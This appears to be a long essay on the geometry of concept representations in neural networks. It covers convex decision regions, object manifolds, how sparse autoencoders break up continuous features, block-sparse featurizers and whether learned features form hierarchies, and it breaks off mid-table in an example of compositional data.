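Since 1990, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors has argued that natural concepts are convex regions of a space in which distance represents how different two things seem to people. The idea excludes "grue", at least in a space of colour and time. A green emerald first observed before time t and a blue one first observed after it are both grue, but an emerald halfway between them is blue-green and therefore not grue.

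Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues' *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) summarises his reasons and turns the idea into a test for networks. One reason is that convexity helps people generalise. Nobody meets exactly the same object twice, so a concept must cover more than the examples it was learned from. Someone who has met a small terrier and a large one, and treats "terrier" as a convex region, can apply the word to every size in between.

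A simple way of learning from few examples also produces convex regions. Suppose a learner remembers one typical example of each category and assigns each new thing to the nearest one. The points nearer to the typical dog than to the typical cat all lie on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true for the dog and every other category, and the dog region is the overlap of all these sides, so it is convex. One example per category is therefore enough to divide the whole space, though not necessarily well. Combining convex concepts with "and" also gives convex concepts, because the overlap of two convex regions is always convex. If "red" and "round" are convex, so is "red and round", but "red or round" need not be.

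Gärdenfors's remaining reason is that convex concepts help people communicate. He and his colleagues argue that such concepts make it easier for people to negotiate what a word means and to settle on shared concepts.

Convexity cannot be sufficient for a good category, because any flat boundary through activation space, even a random one, produces two convex regions. It may not be necessary either. Whether a category is convex also depends on the space, so it makes sense to ask in which layers it is convex. Averaging the pixels of a left-facing and a right-facing dog head gives a double exposure, so "dog head" is unlikely to be convex among raw images. But a neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to heads facing either way, which suggests that a category can start in separate pieces and come together in later layers.

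The convexity test has an advantage over counting concept detectors because its result does not depend on the choice of axes. Rotating a layer keeps straight lines straight, so a convex region stays convex. The random rotation that removed 80% of the concepts detected in AlexNet would not affect this kind of coherence.

### Straight lines and chains of neighbours

Tětková and colleagues measure convexity in two ways. For straight-line convexity, they take two images that the network assigns to the same class and mark ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations in some layer. They then use the rest of the network to classify each point. The pair's score is the share of the ten points that the network assigns to the original class, and a class's score is the average over many pairs.

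A straight line can pass through places where no real image would put an activation. If activations lie on a curved surface, as they may even for a single feature that varies smoothly, a straight line cuts across the empty space inside the curve. The other measure, graph convexity, avoids this by stepping from one real image to the next:

1. Link every image's activation to its ten nearest neighbours.
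2. Choose two images that the network assigns to the same class and find the shortest path between them along the links.
3. Score the pair by the share of images along the path, not counting the two ends, that belong to the class.

A pair with a direct link scores 1, and a pair with no path between them scores 0.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose nine pictures of cats lie evenly along a half circle of radius 1, and three pictures of dogs lie close together at its centre. The straight line between the cats at the two ends runs through the dogs. If the network classifies six of the ten points on that line as dogs, the pair scores 0.4. But if each picture is linked to its two nearest neighbours, which for every cat are other cats, the shortest path between the same two cats follows the half circle, passes only through cats and scores 1.

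A straight line between two images can also score higher than a chain of neighbours. Sleeping cats and leaping cats might form two groups far apart on the same side of a flat boundary, where the only images between them are a row of dogs on the other side. A straight line from a sleeping cat to a leaping cat never crosses the boundary, so it scores 1. The chain of neighbours has to go through the dogs, so it scores close to 0.

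A category can be in one piece without being convex by either measure. Even in the space of raw images, the classes of trained networks appear to be connected, meaning that a winding path can join any two members without leaving the class. This is evidence against the view that classes are scattered fragments, although a connected region can still have a very complicated shape.

### Convexity in a network trained without labels

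For images, Tětková and colleagues tested data2vec, a 12-layer vision transformer trained without labels to produce the same representation for an image and a partly hidden copy of it. To get categories from it, they trained a single linear layer to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes from the final activations. This classified 47% of 50,000 test images correctly. They also used a version in which the whole network had been fine-tuned on the labels, which classified 84% correctly. They measured convexity at the input to the transformer and after each of its layers, always using the network's final prediction as the category.

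Both kinds of convexity were present throughout the network and were generally higher after fine-tuning. Scores were lower for images than for sound, text and other kinds of data, which Tětková and colleagues attribute to the large number of image classes. Convexity rose with depth, most clearly in a network they tested on wrist-sensor recordings of movement, which had only four classes. Its straight-line convexity rose from about 80% after the first block of layers to 100% at the end.

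The 100% is not a finding, because the mathematics guarantees it. The final step of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the last layer's activations for each class and chooses the class with the highest sum. Suppose one image scores 5 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", and another scores 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". Halfway between them the scores are 4 and 1.5, so "dog" still wins. In general, if a(z) is the dog score at point z and b(z) is the score for any other class, then for every λ between 0 and 1,

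a(λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂) = λa(z₁) + (1 − λ)a(z₂) > λb(z₁) + (1 − λ)b(z₂) = b(λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂)

whenever "dog" wins at both z₁ and z₂. This is true for any weights, including random ones. A network that put dogs and teapots in one class would have a perfectly convex region for that class too. The guarantee probably inflates the scores just before the end as well, because a single transformer layer may change the activations only slightly.

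Graph convexity has no such guarantee, and in the last layer it was below 100%, sometimes far below, so it is the better evidence. If images are assigned to classes at random, the average score is about 1 divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1% for the 1,000 image classes and 25% for the four kinds of movement. All the real scores were well above these baselines.

This baseline is easy to beat, though. Images of similar colour or brightness also tend to have similar activations in an early layer, so grouping photographs by average brightness would probably beat it too. The result rules out the extreme view that the members of a class lie at random among everything else, but it does not show that classes are more convex than other groupings someone might choose.

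The effect of fine-tuning is also expected, because fine-tuning trains the network to separate the same classes that the test measures. The scores before fine-tuning are more informative, because data2vec had trained without labels up to that point. The linear layer that supplied the categories had trained on labels, but it could not change the activations in the layers below.

If Gärdenfors is right that convexity helps learning, classes that are more convex before fine-tuning should be easier to learn during it. Tětková and colleagues compared each class's convexity in the original network with the share of its members that the fine-tuned network recognised. Across all kinds of data combined, the correlation was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for straight-line convexity. Correlations of that size account for only about 5% or 6% of the variation between classes, though they call the association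 strong. Some classes may also be easier for reasons other than convexity. Daisies look much alike, for example, which could make them both more convex at the start and easier to recognise later, even if convexity doesn't help learning.

The work appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, a news item from the researchers' university, says that the more convex the regions are, the better the network will learn a specialist task. The correlations from 2023 support this only as a tendency. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, found that convexity in vision transformers also correlates with how well the networks match data on human behaviour. Gärdenfors's theory would predict this, since he proposed it for human concepts.

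### How object regions shrink with depth

A region has a size and a number of dimensions as well as a shape. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured these in AlexNet and other convolutional networks. They call the set of activations produced by all the images of one object an object manifold. Separability is related to convexity because if a flat boundary separates the activations for dogs from all others, every point on a straight line between two dog activations is also on the dogs' side.

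Their main measure is capacity. They assign each object at random to one of two groups, so that dogs and teapots might be in one and cats and fire engines in the other. A flat boundary can nearly always separate the groups when there are few objects, but nearly always fails beyond some number of objects. The capacity is that number divided by the number of neurons. If all images of an object produced the same activations, the capacity would be 2, the highest possible value. If each object were a collection of M unrelated points, the capacity would be 2/M, or 0.02 for 100 images per object.

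Dimension matters because a flat boundary has to keep each whole manifold on one side. For manifolds that extend without limit in D dimensions, the capacity is 1/(D + ½). This is 0.012 for 80 dimensions and 0.049 for 20, so a layer can separate about four times as many objects at the lower dimension.

Real manifolds are bounded, so Cohen and colleagues calculated an effective dimension and an effective radius from the points that determine where a separating boundary can go. They measured the radius relative to the distance between the centres of different manifolds. For each ImageNet class, they used the highest-scoring 10% of photographs. In AlexNet, the average dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last layer before the output. The radius fell from above 1.4 for the raw pixels to 0.8.

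In an untrained AlexNet, the same measurements improved very little from layer to layer. When the photographs were shuffled among the classes, the trained network's results stayed flat from the first layer to the last. For raw pixels, the real classes were hardly distinguishable from the shuffled ones, so someone who looked only at pixels would have some reason to call "dog" an arbitrary group of images. In the last layers, the capacity for real classes was about ten times what it would be for unrelated points.

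The dimension rose in the middle layers before it fell, and most of the gain in capacity came near the end of the network. A ReLU usually reduced the radius but increased the dimension. Pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small patch of positions, reduced both but usually made the centres of different objects more correlated. The improvement came from trained combinations of these steps.

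To test whether size and dimension explain the gain in capacity, Cohen and colleagues replaced each manifold with a ball of the same effective radius and dimension, and the capacity hardly changed. They then gave the balls the radius measured for raw pixels and changed only the dimension. The capacity ranged from 90% of its full value in early layers to 55% in the last ones. The fall in dimension therefore contributes more than the fall in radius.

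The untrained and shuffled comparisons make this stronger evidence of an effect of training than the convexity scores are. But AlexNet was trained on the labels of these same classes, and a network that separates 1,000 classes with a final linear step must make them separable before that step. The results describe how AlexNet does this, but they cannot show that it would form compact regions for categories it was not trained on. The data2vec case is more useful for that question.

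### Adding points from several convex regions

A network may not assign each category a single region of its own. A photograph of a brown rabbit belongs with other rabbits, other brown things and other fluffy things. Fel and colleagues propose, as a working hypothesis, that DINOv2 represents such an image as a sum of points from several convex regions. One point might lie near "rabbit" in a region for animals, another near "brown" in a region for colours, and another near "fluffy" in a region for textures. The corners of each region are landmarks, and an activation expresses a concept by being close to a landmark, not by extending far along a direction. They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis because the set of all possible sums is a Minkowski sum.

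Fel and colleagues came to this idea through oddities in their dictionary of 32,000 directions. More of the directions were alike than in a random dictionary or one built to spread its directions as far apart as possible. Few would be alike if DINOv2 packed in as many nearly perpendicular features as it could. Other directions came in opposite pairs, like the two ends of one scale. Within a single photograph, the patches' activations varied smoothly between a few extremes, even after the researchers removed the information about each patch's position.

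The design of a transformer could produce convex regions. Each attention head, the component that lets one token draw on others, takes a weighted average of lists of numbers from the tokens. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so the average lies within the smallest convex region that contains those lists. Suppose one head averages (0, 0) and (4, 0) with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, giving (3, 0), and another averages (0, 0) and (0, 2) equally, giving (0, 1). The layer adds the two results to get (3, 1). With other weights, the sum could be any point in a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high.

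This argument is correct, but like the proof about the last layer, it holds for both random and trained weights. The lists that a head averages also change from image to image, so the argument does not show that animals or colours have fixed regions. The layer then adds the result to the token's previous activations, which may not have come from any such region. Experiments are needed to determine whether DINOv2 has stable regions with meaningful corners.

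In the first of three preliminary tests that Fel and colleagues report, about ten landmarks per image were enough to rebuild the activations at least as well as a sparse autoencoder did. But this comparison favors the landmarks, because they have to fit only one image, while the autoencoder's dictionary has to fit all images. In the second test, the strengths of the landmarks fell into blocks, as one would expect if groups of landmarks belong to the same region. The larger dictionary had shown little sign of such groups.

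The last test compared straight lines between activations with paths that step from neighbour to neighbour, and only the paths stayed close to real activations. Fel and colleagues take this as a sign that activations lie along the faces of the regions. However, a sum of convex regions is itself convex, so if activations filled the whole sum, the straight lines should have stayed close to them too. So the activations occupy at most part of a convex region and leave much of it empty. This is consistent with the straight-line scores for data2vec, since a network can assign a point to "dog" even if no photograph would ever produce it.

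Steering, which means changing a network's behaviour by pushing its activations towards a concept, offers another test of the hypothesis. If a concept is a landmark rather than a direction, the effect should stop growing once the activations reach it. Other researchers have found that the effect of steering with the latents of sparse autoencoders levels off, or even reverses, when they push too hard. That fits the hypothesis, but it would also happen if a hard push took the activations outside the range in which the network works properly.

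Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations alone may not reveal the regions. A regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of three line segments, and also of two triangles pointing in opposite directions. The three segments might represent three scales, such as light to dark, while the two triangles might represent two choices among three kinds of thing. Both descriptions produce the same set of points, and Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. They suggest choosing between such descriptions using the attention weights and the separate output of each head, which show how the network formed the sum.

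## Features that vary continuously, and methods that break them up

The curve neurons of InceptionV1 respond to orientation, which changes smoothly and returns to its starting point after a full turn. If the activations change in the same way, the activations for curves at every angle form a closed loop. Researchers call this a concept manifold, which is a low-dimensional, often curved set of activations along which one feature varies continuously. A loop does not lie along any single direction, so a method that looks only for single directions describes it in pieces. Someone who sees only the pieces may conclude that the network divides up orientation arbitrarily.

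### Why sparsity breaks up a circle

In the simplest case, a curve at angle θ produces the activations (cos θ, sin θ) in a layer with two neurons, so the activations for all angles form a circle of radius 1. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct every point on this circle with four latents, pointing right, up, left and down. It needs two latents per axis because a latent's strength cannot be negative. A curve at 0° uses one latent at strength 1. A curve at 45° uses two at strength 0.71, which add up to 1.41, so its sparsity penalty is 41% higher than at 0°.

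A latent pointing at 45° would remove the extra penalty for that curve, but a curve at 22.5° would still need two latents. With n evenly spaced latents, the largest total strength any curve needs is 1/cos(180°/n), which gets closer to 1 as n grows. Extra latents also help an autoencoder that limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing their strength. If only one latent can be active, and it points φ degrees away from the curve's activation, the smallest squared error is sin²φ.

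| Evenly spaced latents | Largest total strength needed for a perfect match | Largest squared error with one active latent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 0.15 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.02 |

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on this circle. The latents spread out around it, each firing on its own arc, and adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens. Latents that cover a circle can't represent other features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent. Each extra latent on the manifold still lowered the loss a little, and an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

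But real curves also vary in strength, from faint to sharp. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre, which represents strength, vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension (for a circle, the original four). This is probably because these autoencoders switch each latent on at a fixed threshold, so the arc it covers changes with strength. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 fires within 26 degrees of its own direction on a circle of radius 1, within 63 degrees on a circle of radius 2, and never on a circle of radius 0.5. An autoencoder that keeps only the strongest latents compares them with each other, so varying strength may not stop it from breaking up the circle.

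Michaud and colleagues leave open how often this happens in practice. They trained an autoencoder with 7,680 latents on the InceptionV1 layer that contains the curve neurons, and a sizeable share of the latents pointed in almost the same direction as another latent. These may cover neighbouring stretches of one manifold. But two identical latents, each at half strength, incur the same total penalty as one at full strength, so some of them may be duplicates.

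### Capture, tiling, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give names to the ways in which an autoencoder can represent a manifold:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents, about as many as the manifold has dimensions, rebuilds every point on it.
- Tiling: different latents cover different stretches of the manifold, and only their combined activity shows the position on it.
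- Shattering: tiling in which different stretches activate almost entirely different latents.
- Dilution: tiling in which the sets of active latents overlap heavily, yet no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

Stated exactly, a group S captures a manifold to within an error ε if, for every activation x on it,

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the latents in S, zᵢ(x) is the strength of latent i and dᵢ is its direction. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealized encoder achieves capture if the autoencoder's reconstruction is good, some group of latents spans the right space, and no two directions in the dictionary are too similar. For a circle, the directions must be more than about 71 degrees apart. Neighbours among 24 latents on a circle are only 15 degrees apart, so a dictionary that has already tiled the circle does not meet the condition.

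They then built synthetic data from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, with four present in each example. The autoencoder captured the manifolds best when it could use about four latents at a time. A higher limit caused dilution, where many redundant latents fired for each point. The same manifold can therefore be captured whole or in pieces, depending on a setting the researcher chooses.

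Bhalla and colleagues' evidence from real networks comes from one language model, Llama-3.1-8B, in whose activations the days of the week form a circle and the years form a spiral. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on one layer, and on average each needed far more latents to rebuild a manifold than the manifold has dimensions. For years, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, and others on years in the same decade. For days, the boundaries between latents depended on the kind of autoencoder. Some kinds divided the space by angle and others by flat cuts, which suggests that the exact boundaries come from the autoencoder. The model does seem to use the circle itself, because gradually moving an activation from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" gradually changed the probabilities of the words the model produced.

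After training, researchers can try to regroup the latents that belong to the same manifold. Such latents tend either to fire together or to exclude each other, so Bhalla and colleagues estimated the direct link between each pair of latents, controlling for the activity of all the others, and looked for tightly linked groups. This recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions worked much worse, since latents on neighbouring stretches of a manifold need not point the same way. Bhalla and colleagues call their method a workaround, because a latent that belongs to several manifolds blurs the groups.

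### Blocks of directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, try to avoid the pieces in the first place. Their block-sparse featurizer (BSF) is a variant of the sparse autoencoder whose dictionary entries are small groups of directions, called blocks. It assumes that an activation is a sum of points, one from each of the few manifolds present in the image, plus some noise:

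x = m₁ + m₂ + … + noise

For a patch on a sunlit jug, m₁ might be a point on a manifold of lighting and m₂ a point on a manifold of curves. The hypothesis about convex regions in DINOv2 describes an activation as a similar sum, but the manifolds here can be loops or other curved shapes.

In the version that Fel and colleagues use most, each activation goes through these steps:

1. Measure the activation along every direction in a block. The directions are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The results are the block's coordinates, and they can be negative.
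2. Calculate the length of this list of coordinates, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.
3. Do the same for every block, keep the k blocks with the greatest lengths, and set the coordinates of the rest to zero.
4. Multiply the remaining coordinates by their directions, and add up the results to rebuild the activation.

Training adjusts the directions and one overall scaling factor to reduce the squared error. Two other versions don't require the directions to be perpendicular, and one of these replaces the fixed number of active blocks with a penalty on their lengths.

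On the circle of orientations, a block with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives a curve at 30° the coordinates (0.87, 0.5) and a curve at 120° the coordinates (−0.5, 0.87). Both vectors have length 1. The length measures how strongly the feature is present, and the coordinates show its position on the circle. One active block is enough for any curve, so dividing the circle among several blocks would not reduce the number of active blocks. Rotating the two directions within their plane would change the coordinates but not the length, so the individual directions have no special meaning.

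Fel and colleagues also derive the method from assumptions about the activations. Suppose each feature is usually absent but, when present, is equally likely to be anywhere within a ball in its own few dimensions. The most probable explanation of an activation is then the one that minimizes

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. There is one fixed charge for using a feature, and no further charge for its position. A standard autoencoder has a charge for each direction, so it can reduce its loss by replacing a feature's two or three directions with a single one that is roughly right for a small stretch.

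### Synthetic data and the cost in bits

To test whether blocks recover known manifolds, Fel and colleagues created 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were straight lines and half were curved shapes such as circles and spheres. Each example was the sum of points from four features. For each feature, they chose the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence, then measured how much of the variation in the feature's contribution to the examples that block could reconstruct.

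The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect, while a standard sparse autoencoder scored about 0.53. The autoencoder could use as many latents for each feature as the feature had dimensions, so the blocks did not score higher simply because they had more directions. Multidimensional units are not enough for a high score, since a method that assigns each activation to one multidimensional region scored 0.38. Its score rose to 0.88 when Fel and colleagues let it add points from several regions.

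The data followed exactly the model that the blocks assume. This shows that blocks can find such manifolds where they exist, but not that vision networks contain them. For real activations nobody knows the right answer, so Fel and colleagues compared the methods by how many bits they need to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Dennett's test for a real pattern rests on the same idea. The description has four parts:

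bits = log₂ C(G, k) + coordinates + remainder + share of the dictionary

The first term is the code length for specifying which k of the G blocks are active. The remainder is what the blocks fail to explain, and the last term is the code length of the dictionary divided by the number of activations that use it.

Suppose there are 100 blocks of three directions each, and four are active. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four blocks from 100, so identifying them takes about 22 bits. A standard autoencoder with the same 300 directions, 12 of them active, needs log₂ C(300, 12), or about 70 bits. Both descriptions include 12 coordinates, but the autoencoder can use any 12 directions, while the blocks come in fixed sets of three. The blocks may therefore fit the activation less well, leaving a larger remainder to describe, which would offset some of the bits saved.

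Fel and colleagues chose an accuracy for DINOv3 at which a simple classifier could still name objects almost as well as before. At that accuracy, blocks needed fewer bits than single directions for every dictionary size and number of active blocks they tried, and the best block size was between two and four. However, they kept the number of units and the number active fixed as they enlarged the blocks, so the number of bits needed for indexing never changed. Blocks needed fewer bits overall because they left a smaller remainder to encode, which more than made up for the additional coordinates.

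The advantage is also less clear than a single best block size would suggest. In the version with a fixed number of active blocks but no perpendicular directions, the best size ranged from one to three, and a block of size one is a single direction. Fel and colleagues trust the general trend more than any exact figure because the differences near the minimum were small.

### One block for every orientation

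InceptionV1 is a useful test because researchers already knew a lot about how it detects curves. Each of its ten curve neurons responds to only a limited range of orientations, and so does each of the extra curve latents that Gorton found in the gaps between them.

Fel and colleagues trained a featurizer with blocks of 16 directions and found one block that was active for curves at every angle. They then drew curves at steadily increasing angles and recorded the block's contribution to the rebuilt activations, m(θ). As the curve made a full turn, this contribution traced a closed loop. Small turns of the curve moved the contribution a short way along the loop, so it varied continuously with the angle.

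The loop is more complicated than a circle. Any closed loop can be written as a sum of harmonics:

m(θ) = constant + a₁ cos θ + b₁ sin θ + a₂ cos 2θ + b₂ sin 2θ + …

where each a and b is a list of numbers, one for each neuron. The first harmonic goes round once as the curve makes a full turn. The second goes round twice, so it is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. The third repeats every 120 degrees. In the block, these three harmonics accounted for 89% of the variance.

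To check that the higher harmonics were not just noise, Fel and colleagues fed the block an artificial input made of the first harmonic plus random noise. The noise had the same total variance as the part of the real input outside the first harmonic.

| Share of variance | 1st harmonic | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own response to curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Block's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
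| First harmonic plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The noise contributed almost nothing to the second and third harmonics, and each made up a larger share of the network's own response than of the block's contribution. The higher harmonics therefore come from the network. They could also explain why, as Olah's team observed earlier, some families of neurons respond equally to a shape and to the same shape turned by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues think these neurons use the second harmonic.

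But neurons that each respond to a slice of orientations would produce these harmonics anyway, so the harmonics need not be additional features. Suppose evenly spaced neurons respond with strength ReLU(cos φ − 0.5), where φ is the angle between the curve and the neuron's preferred orientation. Each neuron fires only when the curve is within 60 degrees of its preferred orientation. The first harmonic accounts for about 61% of the variance in their combined response, the second for 30% and the third for 8%. The real neurons have a somewhat different mix, but the calculation shows that "ten overlapping slices" and "one loop with several harmonics" can describe the same activations.

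Fel and colleagues claim that the many curve latents are an artefact of the autoencoder, not a property of the network. They are probably right about the latents, whose number depends on the dictionary's size and how strictly sparsity is enforced. But InceptionV1's ten curve neurons are part of the network itself. A ReLU sets each neuron's output to zero outside its own range of orientations, and later neurons receive the ten outputs through separate weights. InceptionV1 therefore divides orientation into ranges, but they overlap enough for the neurons' combined activity to change smoothly.

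### How many dimensions a concept has

In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found blocks for many kinds of gradual variation. One block covers both cabbages and cauliflowers, and synthetic images generated for points along a path through it change gradually from leaves to florets. The clearest case is lighting, which computer graphics can control exactly. The researchers rendered twelve objects with the sun in different positions and ranked the blocks by how closely their contributions followed the sun's movement. One block's activity followed the brightness of the objects, and another's followed the amount of shadow. They picked these two from thousands of blocks, so some match was likely by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why both responded in much the same way to objects as different as a cow and a teapot.

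To count the dimensions a block uses, Fel and colleagues calculated its stable rank, which compares the total spread of its coordinates with the spread along the widest direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the activity lies along one line. It averaged only between two and four, even in blocks with 16 directions, and they conclude that visual concepts in DINOv3 are typically about three-dimensional. But they also calculated the effective rank, which gives more weight to the narrower directions, and by that measure two of the three versions used roughly ten of the 16. Two to four dimensions therefore contain most of the variation, but not all of it.

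Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, suggest that the number of dimensions is low because images are flat views of a three-dimensional world. This argument is loose, because a manifold can occupy more dimensions than the number of ways in which it varies. For example, a curve's orientation varies in only one way, but it occupies two dimensions when represented as a circle and can occupy six when represented as a loop with three harmonics.

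There is also some evidence that networks use these manifolds. In SDXL, which generates images from text, Fel and colleagues set the coordinates of a "pretzel" block to different points that real activations had reached. The pretzel's twists changed in the picture, but it remained a pretzel. Moving through a "hat" block changed the brim and the crown. The evidence is a series of example pictures without a score, but it shows that the coordinates causally affect the output.

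### Blocks can also split a feature

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) found that using blocks only partly removes the pieces, which suggests that looking for single directions is not their only cause. The synthetic data again had 128 features, half of them curved, with four present in each example. The featurizer had 256 blocks of three directions, with exactly four active, which should have been ideal for this data. The paper compared it with a standard autoencoder of the same size, both on its own and after two procedures that group its latents into manifolds.

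| Average recovery (1 is perfect) | Features occur independently | Some features tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Latents grouped after training | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.41 and 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Blocks did best, by a wide margin when features tended to occur together. But many features were split across two blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained the featurizer ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one run, but some split in other runs. Because the data never changed, the splits cannot reflect a real division in the features.

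Two blocks that share a manifold tend to cover nearly perpendicular directions rather than different stretches, so this kind of split is not tiling. With a spiral, for example, one block might record position around the axis and the other position along it. Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not prevent the splits, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every feature split. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. The two blocks in a pair began to respond to the same feature at about the same time, became more alike for a while, and then moved apart until each covered what the other missed, though the researchers are not sure why.

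The proposed repair, Tournament Top-K, changes how the featurizer chooses its active blocks. The featurizer goes through the blocks from strongest to weakest, skips any that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted, and records a win for the accepted block. Because two overlapping blocks can no longer be active together, each must learn to rebuild the whole feature alone, which makes them more alike. Once their overlap passes a higher limit, the block with more wins permanently excludes the other. On the data whose features tend to occur together, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

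The repair has so far worked on synthetic data. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ordinary block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3 and CLIP and found that most features were spread over several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the expected effect on the features they were testing. So although InceptionV1 has a single block for curves, a block does not reliably correspond to one concept.

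### What blocks take for granted

Blocks can also group unrelated features. A block of three directions can hold three features that each need only one, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found synthetic examples of this. Anyone measuring such a block would count one three-dimensional concept instead of three one-dimensional ones. They tried to avoid the problem by mixing blocks of one, two and three directions, but features were assigned to blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there, even though a better arrangement had a lower loss.

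The finding that most concepts in DINOv3 have several dimensions is weaker because a block could combine several separate features. Fel and colleagues point out that the coordinates in a typical block form a connected cloud, whereas three features that never occur together would form three separate arms. But features that often occur together, such as fur and whiskers, could fill the space between the arms and also form a cloud. For curves and lighting, the researchers varied one property at a time and could see which one the block tracked. They have not done this for most of the 32,000 concepts included in the average.

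Some of the comparisons also give blocks an advantage. Fel and colleagues report that the best block for an ImageNet class detects that class better than the best single latent does, but they used the class labels to choose the most useful direction within each block. A single latent offers no such choice. They treat their larger assumption, the sum of manifolds, as a hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and "partly hope".

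### Features that seem to switch on and off

Some features may be discrete, and a method designed for smooth variation could hide this. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues for discrete features in Dora-VAE, a network that compresses and reconstructs three-dimensional shapes. Dora-VAE represents a shape by up to 4,096 points, each with a list of 64 numbers. When Miao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on these lists, most of its latents were active in stripes along one axis. Each of these latents indicated that a point was in a certain region, not how far along the axis it was. The latents divided position this way even though it is continuous and three features, one per axis, might seem enough to represent it.

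They then removed latents gradually, in steps of 5%, and measured the error in the rebuilt shape. They did this 848,000 times on 53,000 objects. The error typically changed little at first, then rose quickly, then levelled off, and the jump was sharper for latents with a larger effect. Parts of a shape also vanished and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding across, so the effect of the latents resembles a switch. When they replaced one latent with another for a different region, the part moved there and kept its form, so the latents clearly affect the output.

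Tiling could produce the same stripes. Miao and colleagues used an autoencoder with single directions and an average of eight active latents, and this kind of tool breaks a continuous feature into pieces. Dora-VAE also receives each position in a code designed to make different locations easy to tell apart, which may explain why some latents fire in several evenly spaced stripes.

The sudden jumps in error are harder to explain away, but they are not conclusive either. Weakening the latent for 0° moves the activation towards the centre of the circle of orientations, where no real curve would put it, rather than round the circle towards 10°. A network could respond abruptly to such an activation even if it represents orientation smoothly. A fairer test would move the activation along the path that real shapes take from one stripe to the next, and check whether the part moves gradually or jumps.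 When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations this way between days of the week in Llama, the output changed smoothly.

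## Whether the levels form a real hierarchy

An autoencoder can break up a single feature, and it can also hide or invent relations between features. People call "edges, then textures, then parts, then objects" a hierarchy, but they use that word for three different arrangements, and a network could have any one of them without the others.

### Layers, parts and kinds

In the least demanding sense, a hierarchy is an order of layers in which later layers respond to more complicated things than earlier ones. The words that Dorszewski and colleagues assigned to neurons in transformers are evidence for this order, and so are the counts of colour and object detectors from Network Dissection. But a network could have this order without representing any parts. For example, it might detect fur in an early layer and then recognise dogs by how much of the image is furry.

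In a hierarchy of parts and wholes, later features must combine earlier ones in a sensible way, as a car combines wheels and windows. We can test this directly only by examining a network's weights or intervening on the network. The car and dog-head circuits in InceptionV1 are the best examples so far, but they are only a few circuits in one network.

General and specific categories, such as "dog" and "terrier", form a different kind of hierarchy from wholes and parts, such as a car and its wheels. "Dog" and "terrier" may both be features of the same layer, so the order of layers is little help in judging whether a network has this hierarchy. Evidence for it would be that the network represents related categories similarly, and that the general feature is active whenever the specific one is.

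### An artificial world made of parts

Training depends only on the network's final answer, so it is not obvious why the network should learn real parts. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation based on artificial data called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each class consists of a few high-level features, each of these consists of a few lower-level ones, and so on for L levels. At every level, the same feature can be composed in m different ways, called synonyms.

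A small invented example has two levels and two synonyms for everything. Each image is a row of four marks, and each mark is a curve, a dot or a line.

| Whole or part | Ways to compose it |
|---|---|
| Dog | head + body, or body + head |
| Car | wheel + body, or body + wheel |
| Head | curve + dot, or dot + line |
| Wheel | curve + curve, or line + dot |
| Body | line + line, or curve + line |

A dog can therefore be "curve, dot, line, line". Two orders, two heads and two bodies make eight possible dogs, and there are also eight cars. The two heads differ in both positions, and "curve, dot" has more in common with the wheel "curve, curve" than with the other head, so someone who compared only the marks would call "head" an arbitrary category.

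The labels reveal that it is not. Count how often each pair of marks appears in the left half of the sixteen images:

| Left half | Part | Dogs | Cars | Weight after one training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curve, dot | head | 2 | 0 | 1.1 |
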